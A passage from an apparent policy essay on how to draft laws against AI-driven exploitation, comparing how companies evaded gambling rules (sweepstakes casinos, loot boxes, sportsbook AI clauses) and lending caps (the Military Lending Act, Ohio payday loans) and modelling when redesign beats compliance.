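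Greenberg would write laws around known categories of technology and let courts and agencies decide whether an invention belongs in one. Linford accepts most of Greenberg's criticism but doubts the remedy, because each narrow category has its own uncertain boundary. This objection seems right for AI, since a statute that listed neural networks, decision trees and regression models would give lawyers three boundaries to dispute.

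Greenberg's worry about prediction also matters less here than in copyright. A copyright rule can suppress a useful invention, so applying it to new technology may do great harm that goes unseen. Extending a ban on exploiting problem gamblers to a new tool does little such harm, because exploiting them is no more useful when the tool is new. The zone of doubt is a more serious problem, because honest persuasion and manipulation are hard to tell apart.

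### How do laws fall out of step, and who should fix them?

Lyria Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) describes four ways technological change causes trouble for law. A new activity may need a law of its own. It may be unclear how an existing law applies. A law may now cover too much or too little, or it may have lost its purpose. New York's labour law, which Crootof and Ard cite, still requires a seat for the operator in public passenger elevators that have an operator, though few elevators need one today.

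These problems need different fixes. If a chatbot recommends a sponsored product and it is unclear whether the recommendation counts as an "advertisement", a court or regulator can settle the question by interpreting the existing law. But if the law forbids only false statements and a sportsbook sends a truthful offer when a gambler is most vulnerable, interpretation probably won't help and the legislature has to act.

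Crootof and Ard similarly recommend that, before drafting, lawmakers ask whether the doubt concerns how a law applies, whether it still serves its aims, or which institution should decide. Lawmakers should then choose whether, in the meantime, to allow the technology until someone shows harm (a permissive approach) or restrict it until someone shows that it is safe (a precautionary approach). After that, they can extend an existing law, write a new one or rethink the whole system of regulation.

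A rule that names a technology also leaves the legislature with more control later, while a neutral rule gives more to judges, prosecutors, regulators and the companies' own lawyers. Those lawyers can find inventive uses for a law. For example, Airbnb, the home-rental site, has invoked a US law meant to protect online speech to challenge local limits on short-term rentals.

Companies can also influence specific rules while they are being drafted. In 2013, after intensive lobbying, California created a category called "transportation network companies" for businesses such as Uber, with fewer obligations than taxi companies had. A law that names AI could likewise end up giving companies that use it lighter duties.

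### When does a company redesign its practice?

A company can also obey a law's wording while defeating its purpose. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan called this "creative compliance" in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), which draws on British company accounts. Companies that wanted to hide debts placed the borrowing in businesses that they controlled in practice but that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. Because the definition was precise, they knew exactly what to avoid.

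McBarnet and Whelan doubted that open standards would solve the problem for long. Companies press regulators to explain what a broad principle requires, and each detailed answer gives them new wording to work around.

A simple model shows when this kind of evasion is worthwhile. A company whose practice becomes illegal has three options:

- Stop, and lose the profit *L* that the practice earned.
- Carry on, with a probability *p* of getting caught. It would then pay a fine *F* and have to stop anyway, so the expected cost is *p* × (*F* + *L*).
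- Redesign the practice so that the law no longer applies, at a cost *C*. This includes any profit that the new version fails to earn.

The company redesigns when that is cheaper than each of its other options, which means *C* must be less than both *L* and *p* × (*F* + *L*). The expected penalty and the lost profit both make redesign more attractive.

Suppose a sportsbook earns $5 million a year from a model that times its offers. Replacing the model with a fixed rule costs $200,000 and loses $1 million of the profit, so *C* is $1.2 million. The figures are invented, and the table gives costs in millions of dollars.

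| Law | Chance of getting caught | Fine | Cost of stopping | Expected cost of carrying on | Cost of redesign | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-timed offers | 40% | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | Redesign |
| Same ban, larger fine | 40% | 100 | 5 | 42 | 1.2 | Redesign |
| Clear ban on offers to people who show warning signs | 40% | 10 | 5 | 6 | About 5 | Stop |
| Vague ban on manipulation | 2% | 10 | 5 | 0.3 | Not needed | Carry on |

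Under the AI ban, a fine ten times larger would not change the company's choice, because a company that redesigns never pays it. The law's wording matters more because it determines *C*. Replacing a model with a threshold costs little, as does adding a day to a loan when a law covers only loans of 91 days or less. But if the law covers offers to people who show signs of problem gambling, the sportsbook can escape it only by giving up the bets that made the practice profitable. Drafters can therefore test a definition by asking whether a company would have to give up anything it values to fall outside it. If not, the company has an incentive to redesign.

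The vague ban fails because regulators enforce it too rarely. If the chance of getting caught were 2%, the fine would have to exceed $245 million to make stopping cheaper than continuing. If the fine were $10 million, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed one in three. Regulators may struggle to reach that rate if they must prove manipulation, a loss and a causal link between them in each case.

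A vague ban can still do damage, because a cautious company might cancel a harmless newsletter for fear of a lawsuit while a reckless one keeps sending midnight bonuses. Crootof and Ard add that an overbroad law can make it harder to pass a better one, partly because legislators think they have already dealt with the problem.

An anti-evasion clause, which treats a disguised transaction according to its substance, can make redesign harder. The AI ban could count a threshold as AI if a company derived it from a model. The sportsbook could no longer rely on the switch to avoid the ban, but a regulator would have to find out where the threshold came from. The clause therefore works only if investigators can get the company's records.

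The model leaves out reputation, conscience and companies' uncertainty about their chance of getting caught. It is better at predicting how each kind of rule tends to fail than how often. It predicts that rules naming a feature companies can change cheaply will fail mostly because companies redesign their products, and that broad conduct rules will fail mostly because enforcement is weak.

### Five measures for comparing real laws

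Evidence from existing laws can test these predictions. Five measures make the fields comparable:

| Measure | Evidence to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of the definition | Harmful practices that the text covers and omits | Broad wording achieves little without enforcement |
| Evidence of evasion | Products or methods that changed just enough to escape | Companies rarely admit the reason for a change |
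| Cases brought and won | Lawsuits, penalties and defeats in court | Few cases can mean obedience or neglect |
| Lawful activity caught | Harmless conduct that the rule stopped or burdened | Companies may exaggerate, and people who quietly gave up leave no record |
| Years taken to repair a gap | Time from the first known evasion to an effective fix | Gaps that nobody has closed are easy to leave out of an average |

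The measures need to be read together, since a law with no recorded evasion and no cases might be a complete success, or companies might be ignoring it because nobody checks.

Lawmakers may also write a narrow rule because a broad one has failed, or because an industry is powerful enough to resist anything wider. The narrow rule's poor record would then partly reflect a harder problem. Fields differ in how much money regulators have and whether victims can sue, so a difference in results may have little to do with the rule's wording.

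The biggest limit is that many of the precedents name a product or a channel, such as a short loan or a telephone call, rather than a technology. They still help predict redesign, because a company can escape any of these rules by changing the named feature. But the cost of the change varies. A sportsbook can cheaply replace a model that times offers, but a persuasive chatbot would be much harder to replace, because a script can't answer a customer's objections and trained staff cost far more. Product rules that companies escaped by editing a contract are therefore a better guide to bans on AI-timed offers than to bans on AI conversation.

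## What happened under gambling law?

In most US states, an activity is gambling if the player pays something (called "consideration" in law), chance decides the result and the winner gets a prize. A free prize draw has no payment, a chess tournament involves little chance and an ordinary pinball machine gives no prize, so businesses can usually run them without a gambling licence.

The test isn't tied to any technology, and it applies to dice, slot machines and websites alike. A company can still try to avoid it by removing one of the three parts from its product, and has a strong incentive to do so if its customers will keep losing money much as before.

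### How sweepstakes casinos argued that nobody had paid

Sweepstakes casinos are websites that offer slots, table games and lottery-style games without a gambling licence. Venable's *States Escalate Crackdown on Sweepstakes Casinos and Supporting Companies* (2026) describes the two virtual currencies that many of them use. With invented prices, the scheme works like this:

1. A customer pays $20 for 20,000 "gold coins". These work on the site's slot machines, but nobody can exchange them for money.
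2. The site adds 20 "sweeps coins" to the purchase as a free bonus.
3. The customer stakes the sweeps coins on the same slot machines and ends up with 35.
4. The site exchanges the 35 sweeps coins for $35.
5. Anyone who would rather not pay can collect a few sweeps coins through a daily bonus or another free method.

The operator then argues that the $20 bought the gold coins and that the sweeps coins were a gift, which anyone could have got for free. If nobody paid to enter, the site is running a promotion rather than a casino. Drinks companies rely on the same reasoning when they print prize codes under bottle caps and let people write in for a free code.

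The difference is that someone who buys a bottle of lemonade usually wants the lemonade. Some people do pay to play slots that never pay out, so gold coins aren't necessarily a sham. But if most buyers want the sweeps coins, the $20 is in effect a stake.

The free entry route costs an operator very little, and it let sites run something close to an online casino in states that had never licensed one. CFDB (2026), a law firm that credits its own research with prompting a crackdown in Illinois, cites an industry report that put sales at $10 billion in 2024, including $762 million in New York. So a technology-neutral rule can be easy to evade too, if one of its elements is easy to disguise.

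### Enforcement under the old law

States could challenge the two-currency argument under existing laws. New York forbids online gambling in which players risk something of value, and redeemable virtual coins count, according to Gaming Intelligence. Under that wording, it hardly matters whether the player bought the coin, because a player who stakes a sweeps coin worth $1 is risking $1.

Legal Sports Report's *New York AG 'Stops Online Sweepstakes' With 26 Cease And Desists* reported in June 2025 that New York's attorney general had sent 26 cease-and-desist letters. One went to VGW, the Australian company behind Chumba Casino, Global Poker and LuckyLand. VGW stopped distributing prize coins on June 2 and planned to end prize play on August 1. Its New York customers could still play its games without prizes, according to Bain's *VGW Says It's Phasing Out Sweepstakes Play In NY*.

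Bain reports in *VGW Reaches Settlement With New York, Agrees To Pay $8 Million* that VGW later agreed to pay the state $8 million and to let eligible customers redeem their coins until August 2027. *NY Hits Sweepstakes Casino Giant VGW With $8 Million Penalty* says the attorney general did not disclose how much VGW had taken from New Yorkers. If VGW had only a tenth of the state's estimated 2024 sales, the settlement would equal about a tenth of its New York sales that year. Its profit would be smaller than its sales because much of the money goes back to players as prizes, but the business may still have been worthwhile despite the payment. Losing the New York market probably cost VGW more than the settlement did.

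Tennessee's attorney general sent about 40 letters. In December 2025 the attorney general's office published a list of more than two dozen casinos that had said they would comply, including all three VGW brands (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2025).

Illinois had more trouble getting operators to comply. On February 5, 2026, the Illinois Gaming Board (2026) announced more than 60 cease-and-desist letters to online casinos and sweepstakes sites. The board based them on the state's existing criminal law on unlicensed games of chance, according to its *Cease and Desist Letters* page. It told each operator to block Illinois residents or stop giving them cash and prizes. Legal Sports Report calls the response mixed. Stake.us, a large site, did not exclude Illinois until May 19, according to Sweepsy's *Yay Casino, Blazesoft Sites End Sweeps Coin Gameplay In Illinois*. Shuffle.us left the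 same month and Dara Casino on June 1. Blazesoft, which runs several sites, ended sweeps-coin play there. A few operators left without receiving a letter.

Dropping the prizes is also a redesign, but regulators had offered that option. Without a prize, the game does not meet the three-part test for gambling. Before, the only argument that it fell outside the test was the disputed claim that it required no payment. Customers may still spend too much on coins, but no longer in the hope of winning money back.

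These exits are fairly good evidence that general gambling law works against large operators once a state enforces it. VGW gave up prize play in New York before the state had a law that named its business model. But by that June the legislatures of Connecticut, Louisiana, Montana and Nevada had all approved bans, and the threat of new law may have made VGW more willing to comply with existing law. A letter or a settlement also doesn't establish that the two-currency argument is wrong. The Social and Promotional Games Association, a trade group, maintained throughout that its members' sites were legal.

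### Laws that name the two currencies

Louisiana's governor vetoed a ban on sweepstakes casinos in 2025 on the grounds that they were already illegal and a new law was unnecessary, as DLA Piper's *States prohibit dual-currency game models* (2026) recounts. A year later the governor signed a ban. DLA Piper, which advises gambling companies, thinks the new state laws have encouraged challenges to activities that people had generally understood to be legal. Because informed people disagree this much about the old law, a statute that names the practice has some value even if it changes nothing else.

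Connecticut, Montana, New Jersey, California and New York passed such laws in 2025. The table shows California's law and the main 2026 laws, which *Sweepstakes Casino Laws in 2026* (Reid, Schaller and Nelson, 2026) describes.

| State | What the law covers | Penalties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (AB 831) | Simulated gambling with a dual-currency system | Fine of $1,000–$25,000, up to a year in jail, or both | January 1, 2026 |
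| Indiana | Online casino or lottery games with two or more currencies | Civil penalty of up to $100,000 | July 1, 2026 |
| Iowa | Any sweepstakes without a licence or other legal authority | Cease-and-desist orders and injunctions | July 1, 2026 |
| Maine | Dual-currency games that simulate a casino | Fine of $10,000–$100,000 and loss of any state gaming licence | Expected mid-July 2026 |
| Louisiana | Dual-currency online sweepstakes games | Fine of up to $100,000 and up to five years in prison | August 1, 2026 |
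| Oklahoma | Dual-currency systems that pay cash prizes or rewards | Felony, with a fine of $500–$2,000 and possible jail | November 1, 2026 |
| Tennessee | Online sweepstakes games | Civil penalties and injunctions under consumer law | Signed May 22, 2026 |

Some of these laws mainly strengthen enforcement. Iowa gave its gaming commission the power to seek injunctions and to order unlicensed operators to stop, and that power covers illegal gambling in general. Tennessee gave its attorney general more authority to investigate. Louisiana raised its maximum fine from $20,000 to $100,000.

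The other laws depend on their definitions, some of which are easier for an operator to get round than others. California's law describes a system in which customers buy one kind of coin bundled with a second kind that the site presents as free. An operator might try to avoid this definition by adding a third currency or merging the two into one. Indiana's law also covers "multi-currency" systems, so its drafters evidently anticipated a third currency. New Jersey's law goes further, mentioning dual currency only as an example of how a player might receive a prize.

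New Jersey's wording is harder to evade, but it could cover more harmless activity. It applies to a promotional contest "whether played online or in person" that people can enter by paying and that awards something of value. Read literally, that would include the prize codes under bottle caps, unless an exemption applies. California avoids this problem with a narrow exception for limited and occasional promotions.

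Several states also made it illegal to help these casinos operate. New York's statute covers payment processors, banks, game suppliers, media affiliates and the companies that check players' locations, and Louisiana and Oklahoma have similar provisions. This may be the most useful part of the laws. A casino run from another country can ignore a letter from Illinois, but however many kinds of coin it uses, it would struggle to collect money from American customers without a payment company, and payment companies have much more to lose.

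Licensed gambling companies stand to gain from all these laws, because sweepstakes casinos compete with them without paying for licences. For example, a bill before the Council of the District of Columbia would ban sweepstakes casinos and legalise online slots and table games for licensed companies, with a preference for existing sportsbook licensees such as FanDuel and DraftKings. Gamblers could still lose money on much the same games, which is close to what Greenberg called pretence.

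It is too early to say whether the named bans work better than the old laws did. Most of the recorded exits followed letters that relied on general gambling law, but those letters came before the bans, many of which have been in force for only a few months.

### Loot boxes in Belgium

A general law can also have the right definition and still achieve very little, as happened in Belgium with loot boxes. These are virtual packages in video games that contain a random item, such as a rare footballer or a weapon, and many games sell them for real money.

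Belgian law treats a game as gambling if players stake something, chance plays at least some part, and someone can win or lose. The prize doesn't have to be worth money, so an item that never leaves the game can count. In April 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes already met this definition, so no new legislation was needed, and it threatened to seek criminal prosecution of companies that sold them without a licence. Some large publishers complied, including Electronic Arts, which in early 2019 stopped selling Belgian players the virtual currency used to buy loot boxes in its FIFA football games.

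Leon Xiao, a legal scholar who studies video games, tested the ban in *Breaking Ban* (2023). He played Belgium's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games of mid-2022 and found that 82 made money by selling random rewards. In an earlier, similar count in Britain, which had no ban, Xiao and two colleagues found loot boxes in 77 of the top 100.

The two counts suggest that Belgium's ban had little effect on the most profitable phone games. They don't show that the ban backfired, because they come from different years and the gap between them is small. The chance of prosecution was so low that companies could sell loot boxes openly, with no need for anything like the sweepstakes casinos' second coin.

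Xiao's method may exaggerate how many companies broke the law. A company that obeyed would earn less in Belgium and might drop out of the top 100, to be replaced by one that didn't. A sample of all games, or of games from large publishers, might show a higher rate of compliance. But this shift is also part of the harm, because an unenforced ban moves customers from companies that obey it to companies that don't. Xiao also warned that such a ban can give parents a false sense of security.

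The number of offenders probably matters here. New York sent 26 letters, and Tennessee about 40. A regulator that pursued loot boxes one game at a time would have far more targets, with new games released every week. But players get nearly every iPhone game through Apple's store. A duty like New York's on companies that support illegal gambling might have let Belgium's regulator deal with Apple first, and with individual developers only when necessary.

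### Two ways to restrict a targeted betting offer

Sweepstakes casinos and loot boxes raised the question of what counts as gambling. The 2026 sportsbook disputes were about how a licensed company may persuade people to gamble more, which is closer to the problem of a bonus offer timed to reach someone after a bad evening.

Colorado and Connecticut took different approaches, and both resemble parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *SAFE Bet Act of 2025* (2025). Representative Paul Tonko of New York introduced that bill, and Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut sponsors it in the Senate. It would prohibit sports betting nationwide except in states whose rules meet federal standards. One standard bars sportsbooks from using AI to track a person's bets, create an offer for a specific person, or create a gambling product such as a microbet. Others limit deposits, advertising and bonuses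 without mentioning AI. Colorado's bill followed these, and Connecticut's borrowed the AI standard almost word for word.

| | SAFE Bet Act (proposed) | Colorado law | Connecticut committee bill | Connecticut law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | No tracking of bets, targeted offers or new products | Not mentioned | The same bans, except for spotting problem gamblers | Not mentioned |
| Deposits | Five in 24 hours, none by credit card | Six per gaming day, none by credit card | No new limit | No new limit |
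| Prompts to bet | No bonus for topping up an empty or nearly empty account | No push notifications or texts that solicit bets or deposits | No promotions aimed at people awaiting a withdrawal | No new limit |
| Advertising | No broadcasts from 8 am to 10 pm or during live events | None aimed at under-21s | New limits at colleges | New limits at colleges |

#### Colorado

Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Protections Against Abusive Practices in Sports Betting* (2026) took effect on August 12, 2026. It doesn't mention algorithms, although one of its sponsors, Senator Matt Ball, blamed "pernicious algorithms" for preying on bettors. The law forbids sportsbooks to send push notifications that solicit bets or deposits. A push notification is an "automatic electronic message", including a text, that appears on a customer's phone while the betting app isn't open. As under the message draft,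 the messages are enough to prove a violation, so nobody has to find out who or what chose the recipient.

The definition doesn't cover a bonus that appears inside the open app. An employee who typed and sent a text by hand could argue that the message wasn't automatic. It is also unclear whether a promotional email counts if it triggers a notification on the phone's lock screen. Sportsbooks that want to reach losing customers may therefore rely more on email and in-app banners, though banners reach only people who have already opened the app.

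The deposit limit is meant to slow down people who chase their losses, and it too works without any judgement about who has a problem. But it caps only the number of deposits, so customers can still make large ones. Under the statute, the limit applies to each "gaming day", a 24-hour period that each sportsbook sets, so a customer could in principle make six deposits just before the day ends and six more just after. FanDuel chose a stricter method, telling customers that each deposit would count for 24 hours from the time they made it, according to SoloAzar's *Colorado Implements New Rules for Sports Betting and Addiction Prevention* (2026). The limit also applies separately to each sportsbook, and Colorado has licensed 13 online ones, so a determined gambler could make 78 deposits in a day.

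The credit-card ban has a small anti-evasion clause that covers deposits that come "indirectly" from a credit card. *Colorado Regulator Moving Forward With Credit Card Funding Ban* (Dorson, 2026) describes a rulemaking session where a compliance manager from the sportsbook Fanatics asked what that word meant. A sportsbook may be unable to tell whether a customer bought a gift card with a credit card. The regulator's representative agreed that this was tricky and suggested that payment processors could find out. Such clauses can still lead to penalties, as when Massachusetts fined DraftKings for letting customers bet with money they had deposited by credit card in other states.

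Colorado's original bill was much stronger. An earlier summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Sports Betting Protections* (2026) includes bans on proposition bets (side bets on, for example, a player's rebounds) and on advertising between 8 am and 10 pm. Legislators removed both. KUNC's *Restrictions to sports gambling in Colorado are signed into law* reports that DraftKings had warned that losing proposition bets would reduce tax revenue, much of which pays for water projects. Legal Sports Report's *New Colorado Sports Betting Rules Effective Wednesday* puts the estimated cost to the state at only $1.6 million, or about 2.5% of projected revenue. The companies presumably had far more at stake, because these bets make up a quarter of all wagers. The credit-card ban survived, but five sportsbooks had already stopped taking credit cards in the previous year.

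Colorado shows that a legislature can pass rules that apply whatever tool a sportsbook uses, but the rules that passed may be the ones that cost the industry least. Their effect on gambling is unknown. Sportsbooks must send the state their first yearly data in February 2028, and the first public report is due in January 2029. The law's new maximum fine of $25,000 applies to credit-card deposits. The regulator can suspend or revoke a licence for a forbidden notification, but it may be reluctant to use this far heavier penalty over a text message.

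#### Connecticut

Connecticut's AI clause did not become law. The first version of the bill banned AI from tracking bets for any purpose. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), the state's gambling regulator, the Department of Consumer Protection, supported the bans on AI-made offers and products but objected that operators commonly use AI to track possible problem gamblers. FanDuel and the Mashantucket Pequot tribe, which offers online betting with DraftKings, made the same point. The committee added an exception and approved the bill by 18 votes to 2 in March 2026.

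On May 4 the Connecticut House replaced the bill's entire text with an amendment that had no AI clause. The Senate agreed the next day, and the governor approved the act on May 19. The General Assembly's page for the bill still lists barring AI from targeting bets among its purposes, which can easily mislead readers about what passed.

The amendment that removed the clause also removed a conduct-based rule that had nothing to do with AI, so the clause's failure shouldn't be attributed to its mention of AI. Some gamblers ask to withdraw their money, then change their minds and bet it while the request is pending. The committee's bill would have stopped sportsbooks from cancelling a pending withdrawal except for reasons such as fraud prevention, and from sending promotions to anyone waiting for one. FanDuel objected that asking for a withdrawal isn't a sign of a problem. The Mashantucket Pequot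 argued that the list of people waiting changes constantly and that payment systems don't connect to marketing systems.

That second objection is hard to accept in full. New Jersey already had a rule against encouraging customers to cancel withdrawals, and its regulator reminded sportsbooks of it in January 2021, according to Legal Sports Report's *Proposed Responsible Gambling Changes In CT Receive Praise, Critiques*. A company that can identify customers likely to respond to a bonus can probably also tell which of them have requested a withdrawal.

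#### The federal bill and the industry's objections

The SAFE Bet Act shows that an AI clause may add little when a bill also has strong conduct rules. The bill would ban betting on a game once it has started, which would remove most microbets, whether a person or a model devised them. It would ban rewards connected to a customer's deposits, bets or losses, leaving few bonuses for a model to personalise. It would also forbid marketing that "recklessly or purposefully" targets problem gamblers. That wording would cover a company that ignored an obvious risk without meaning to target anyone.

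If Congress weakened those other provisions, as Colorado's legislature did with its own bill, the AI clause would matter more, but so would its gaps. For example, a sportsbook could offer the same microbet as long as a person designed it.

The American Gaming Association, the industry's main trade group, called the bill a "slap in the face" to state legislatures and regulators, according to Gaming Intelligence. Its spokesman Joe Maloney told Edelstein for *Artificial Intelligence, Real Consequences* (2025) that without AI, betting apps would look as they did ten years earlier. Edelstein takes this to mean no live betting and fewer proposition bets, which the bill's supporters would see as a reason to vote for it.

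Edelstein also objects that nobody proposes to ban AI from marketing alcohol or fast food. The objection is fair against a rule justified only by AI's power. It has less force against a rule about exploiting problem gamblers, because sportsbooks, unlike breweries, can see each customer's losses as they happen.

The objection that Connecticut's regulator shared is stronger, and the federal bill's AI clause has no exception to answer it.

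As of April 2026, the SAFE Bet Act was still a proposal, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Lawmakers push for federal sports betting safeguards*. *Sports Betting And Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a similar Illinois bill made little progress in 2025. So none of these three AI clauses has yet led to a case, a fine or a documented evasion, and predictions about how sportsbooks would respond are based on analogy.

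Edelstein also warns that unlicensed operators can ignore rules that bind licensed ones. The industry has an interest in saying so, but $10 billion in sweepstakes sales suggests that the risk is real. Connecticut's AI clause covered sports betting platforms and retailers, so an online slots site with two kinds of coin could have kept using AI to choose who got a bonus. The state would have had to rely on its separate ban on sweepstakes casinos to stop it.

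## What happened under lending law?

In 2006 the US Congress passed the Military Lending Act, which capped the cost of loans to military families at 36% a year. For nine years the cap covered only three narrowly defined products, and since October 2016 it has covered most consumer credit. Few laws have applied the same limit under a narrow definition and then a broad one, so the Act is unusually good evidence about how broadly to define what a law covers.

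Lending law is evidence only about how to draft rules. It shows what companies do when a rule depends on a feature they control, such as the length of a contract. It can't show how well a rule restrains persuasion, because these laws mostly govern the terms of loans. A 36% cap, for example, applies whether the borrower saw a misleading advert, talked to a chatbot or walked in unprompted.

### Three products

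A payday loan is a small loan that is usually due on the borrower's next payday, and a title loan uses the borrower's car as security. Both can have an annual percentage rate (APR) of 300% or more. The APR expresses interest and some fees as a yearly rate.

The act set the cap but left the Defense Department to define "consumer credit", apart from exceptions for mortgages and for loans to buy a car or other goods. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Lending Act* lists the products that the Department chose in 2007:

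- payday loans of up to $2,000 and up to 91 days
- title loans of up to 181 days
- loans that the borrower repays from a tax refund

All three had to be "closed-end", meaning a fixed sum lent for a fixed term rather than a line of credit the borrower can draw on repeatedly.

The Department of Defense chose the limits for payday loans carefully. Its *Limitations on Terms of Consumer Credit Extended to Service Members and Dependents* (2007) explains that states with limits allowed payday loans of up to $519 and 46 days on average, and that lenders' websites generally offered no more than $1,500. The Department's limits of $2,000 and 91 days were well above the loans then on sale, but it wrongly assumed that lenders would go on selling those loans.

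Consumer groups warned the Department that lenders could restructure their loans, and many respondents specifically predicted longer terms and lines of credit. But trade associations and federal regulators wanted clear boundaries, and the Department feared that a broad definition would discourage ordinary lending. It kept the narrow definition and promised to watch the market. Days later, in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA and Consumer Groups Respond to Department of Defense Regulations* (2007), the lawyer Lauren Saunders said the Department had given lenders instructions on "How to avoid the cap and keep charging 400 percent interest".

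### How lenders stepped outside the definition

A lender could avoid the 36% cap by adding a day to the loan, adding a dollar to it or calling it a line of credit. A $2,000 loan repaid in a single payment would earn the lender about $180 over 91 days at 36%, but about $1,510 over 92 days at 300%.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces consumer credit law, collected real cases that included two loans that ran for a year (CFPB, 2014). The last column of the table shows what those two loans would have cost under the cap.

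| Loan | Why the cap didn't apply | APR | Charges | Charges at 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,600 to a service member, from a California company | More than $2,000 | 219% | $3,967 | $534 |
| $2,575 title loan to a service member's spouse in Illinois | Longer than 181 days | 300% | $5,720 | $529 |

These figures fit twelve equal monthly payments. If *P* is the sum borrowed and *r* is the monthly rate, each payment is *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−12). For the title loan, *r* is 25%, so the spouse would pay about $691 a month, or $8,295 in all. The $5,720 is therefore the cost of the loan beyond the $2,575 borrowed.

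The size of the California loan was probably deliberate. The state's rate limits stopped at $2,500 at the time, so a loan of $2,600 avoided both laws. In a third case, an offshore internet lender charged a service member in Delaware 584% on a line of credit.

Some banks used the same gap by offering "deposit advances", short loans that they recovered from the customer's next pay deposit, as lines of credit. In the CFPB's sample, service members took out more than $50 million of these loans in a year and paid about $5 million in fees, at rates that typically exceeded 300%.

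The narrow rule still worked for the products it covered. Fox (2012) reports in *The Military Lending Act Five Years Later* that the number of payday lenders near Camp Pendleton in California fell by 70%. Military charities saw far fewer clients in trouble over payday or title loans, and state regulators reported few violations. But near Fort Hood in Texas, there were as many payday shops in 2012 as when the act began, according to Consumerist's *How Predatory Lenders Get Around The Law* (2013). Shop counts are a rough measure because the shops also serve civilians.

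State law explains much of the difference. Fox found that the gaps did most harm in states that allowed other kinds of expensive loans, and through one online lender. Consumer Federation of America's *Gaps in the Military Lending Act Leave Many Service Members Vulnerable* found in March 2013 that over half of service members were stationed in states where high-cost loans outside the act were widely available. The campaign group Texas Appleseed visited shops in Killeen, the town beside Fort Hood, in July 2013 and found companies that had switched to loans repaid in several payments. The group said such loans often cost more than 600% in Texas. How much it cost lenders to redesign their loans, and so whether evading the act was profitable, depended on what other laws allowed.

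A precise definition can fail without anyone trying to evade it, when another lawmaker changes the product. In 2010, to help borrowers, Colorado replaced two-week payday loans with cheaper ones lasting at least six months. That put every Colorado payday loan beyond the 91-day limit, and lenders who obeyed state law could then charge soldiers about 200%.

### The 2015 definition

The Department of Defense's *Limitations on Terms of Consumer Credit Extended to Service Members and Dependents* (2014), a proposal to replace the old rule, conceded that lenders could avoid that rule just by changing the type, length or size of a payday loan, as critics had argued. It added that these "elementary adjustments" were not illegal.

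The Department issued the final rule in July 2015. It covers credit for personal, family or household purposes if it carries a finance charge or the borrower repays it under a written agreement in more than four instalments. The Department took this test from the Truth in Lending Act, a disclosure law that lenders had followed for decades.

The new definition is broad but not vague, because a lender knows whether it charges for credit. A lender also can't stop charging without losing the income that made the loan worth offering, whereas the old definition relied on features that lenders could change at almost no cost.

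More than 350 businesses and trade groups commented on the proposal, and many opposed it. Banking associations had argued that the narrow rule was working as intended, and finance companies warned that service members would lose access to useful loans. In *Limitations on Terms of Consumer Credit Extended to Service Members and Dependents* (2015), the Department of Defense replied that service members could have both protection and good small loans, because many lenders already offered credit below 36%. It expected compliance to cost lenders about $106 million in the first year and $30 million a year after that, and military families to save $100–119 million a year in charges.

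One trade group for payday lenders supported the wider definition, saying it would make protections more consistent. Its support may be partly because the old rule already covered the typical payday loan but not similar products.

The revised rule has gaps too. It doesn't cover rent-to-own shops, which rent out furniture and appliances that customers can eventually own, because the Truth in Lending Act doesn't usually treat such deals as credit. But the rule no longer has a dollar limit or a number of days for lenders to work around.

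The first rule took effect in October 2007. Lenders didn't have to comply with the second, which fixed it, until October 2016, or October 2017 for credit cards.

### Enforcement of the broad rule

Pawnbrokers had asked the Department for an exemption, arguing that a pawn customer can hand over the pledged item and owe nothing more, but they did not get one. In 2021 the CFPB sued FirstCash, which runs more than 1,000 pawnshops, alleging that it had made over 3,600 pawn loans above the cap to military borrowers (National Law Review, *CFPB and Pawn Store Operator to Settle MLA Suit*, 2025). FirstCash settled in July 2025, setting aside $5 million for borrowers and paying a $4 million fine (CFPB, 2025).

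The dispute with MoneyLion, an online lender, was over what counts as the price of a loan. MoneyLion offered loans with low stated rates to customers who paid a membership fee, generally $19.99 to $29 a month. Someone who borrowed $500 for a year at 6% and paid the lower fee would owe about $43 a month on the loan, or $63 with the fee. If the fee counts as a cost of borrowing, the true rate is about 84%.

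The CFPB sued MoneyLion in 2022, alleging that its fees pushed loans over the cap and that its membership offered little besides the loans. In March 2025 a judge allowed that claim to proceed. The two sides settled in November for $1.75 million in redress, according to the CFPB's *MoneyLion Technologies Inc., ML Plus, LLC, and other subsidiaries*, and the company paid no fine.

The settlement also lets MoneyLion leave the membership fee out of the calculation if it discloses the fee clearly and lets borrowers cancel after no more than two months. *Lenders Should Approach the Recent CFPB–MoneyLion Military Lending Act Settlement With Caution*, by the law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson, calls this inconsistent with the regulation's plain language and advises other lenders not to rely on it. Consumer Federation of America (2025) accused the CFPB of trying to "bless" violations of the act.

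A broad definition can therefore cover less without any change to its text if the agency that enforces it accepts a narrow reading. The CFPB changed its position in a year when it dropped most of its other cases. Banking Dive reported that the agency had dismissed 22 enforcement actions in 2025 and had 12 left in active litigation after the MoneyLion settlement.

### Ohio's unused cap

Ohio's experience shows that a strict price limit achieves little if lenders can choose which law to lend under. In 2008 the state legislature passed the Short-Term Loan Act, which capped the price of payday loans at 28%, including fees. The industry asked voters to repeal the cap, but voters upheld it.

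Eight years after the 2008 act, no lender held a licence under it, though Ohio had more than 650 payday shops and a typical APR of 591%, the highest in the country, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Many shops instead had licences under older statutes on small loans and second mortgages. In 2014, in *Ohio Neighborhood Finance v. Scott*, the Ohio Supreme Court allowed a two-week, $500 loan under the second-mortgage statute because nothing in the 2008 act clearly prohibited it.

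The other route used a law on "credit services organizations", which Ohio had written to protect people from credit-repair scams. Standaert (2018), in *What Happened with Payday Loans in Ohio*, describes how it worked:

1. The payday shop registered as a credit broker instead of a lender.
2. A separate company lent the money at 28% interest.
3. The shop charged the borrower a fee for arranging the loan, and the law set no limit on that fee.

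A two-week loan of $300 at an APR of 591% costs the borrower $68. About $3 of that is interest at 28%, so the broker's fee would be the other $65.

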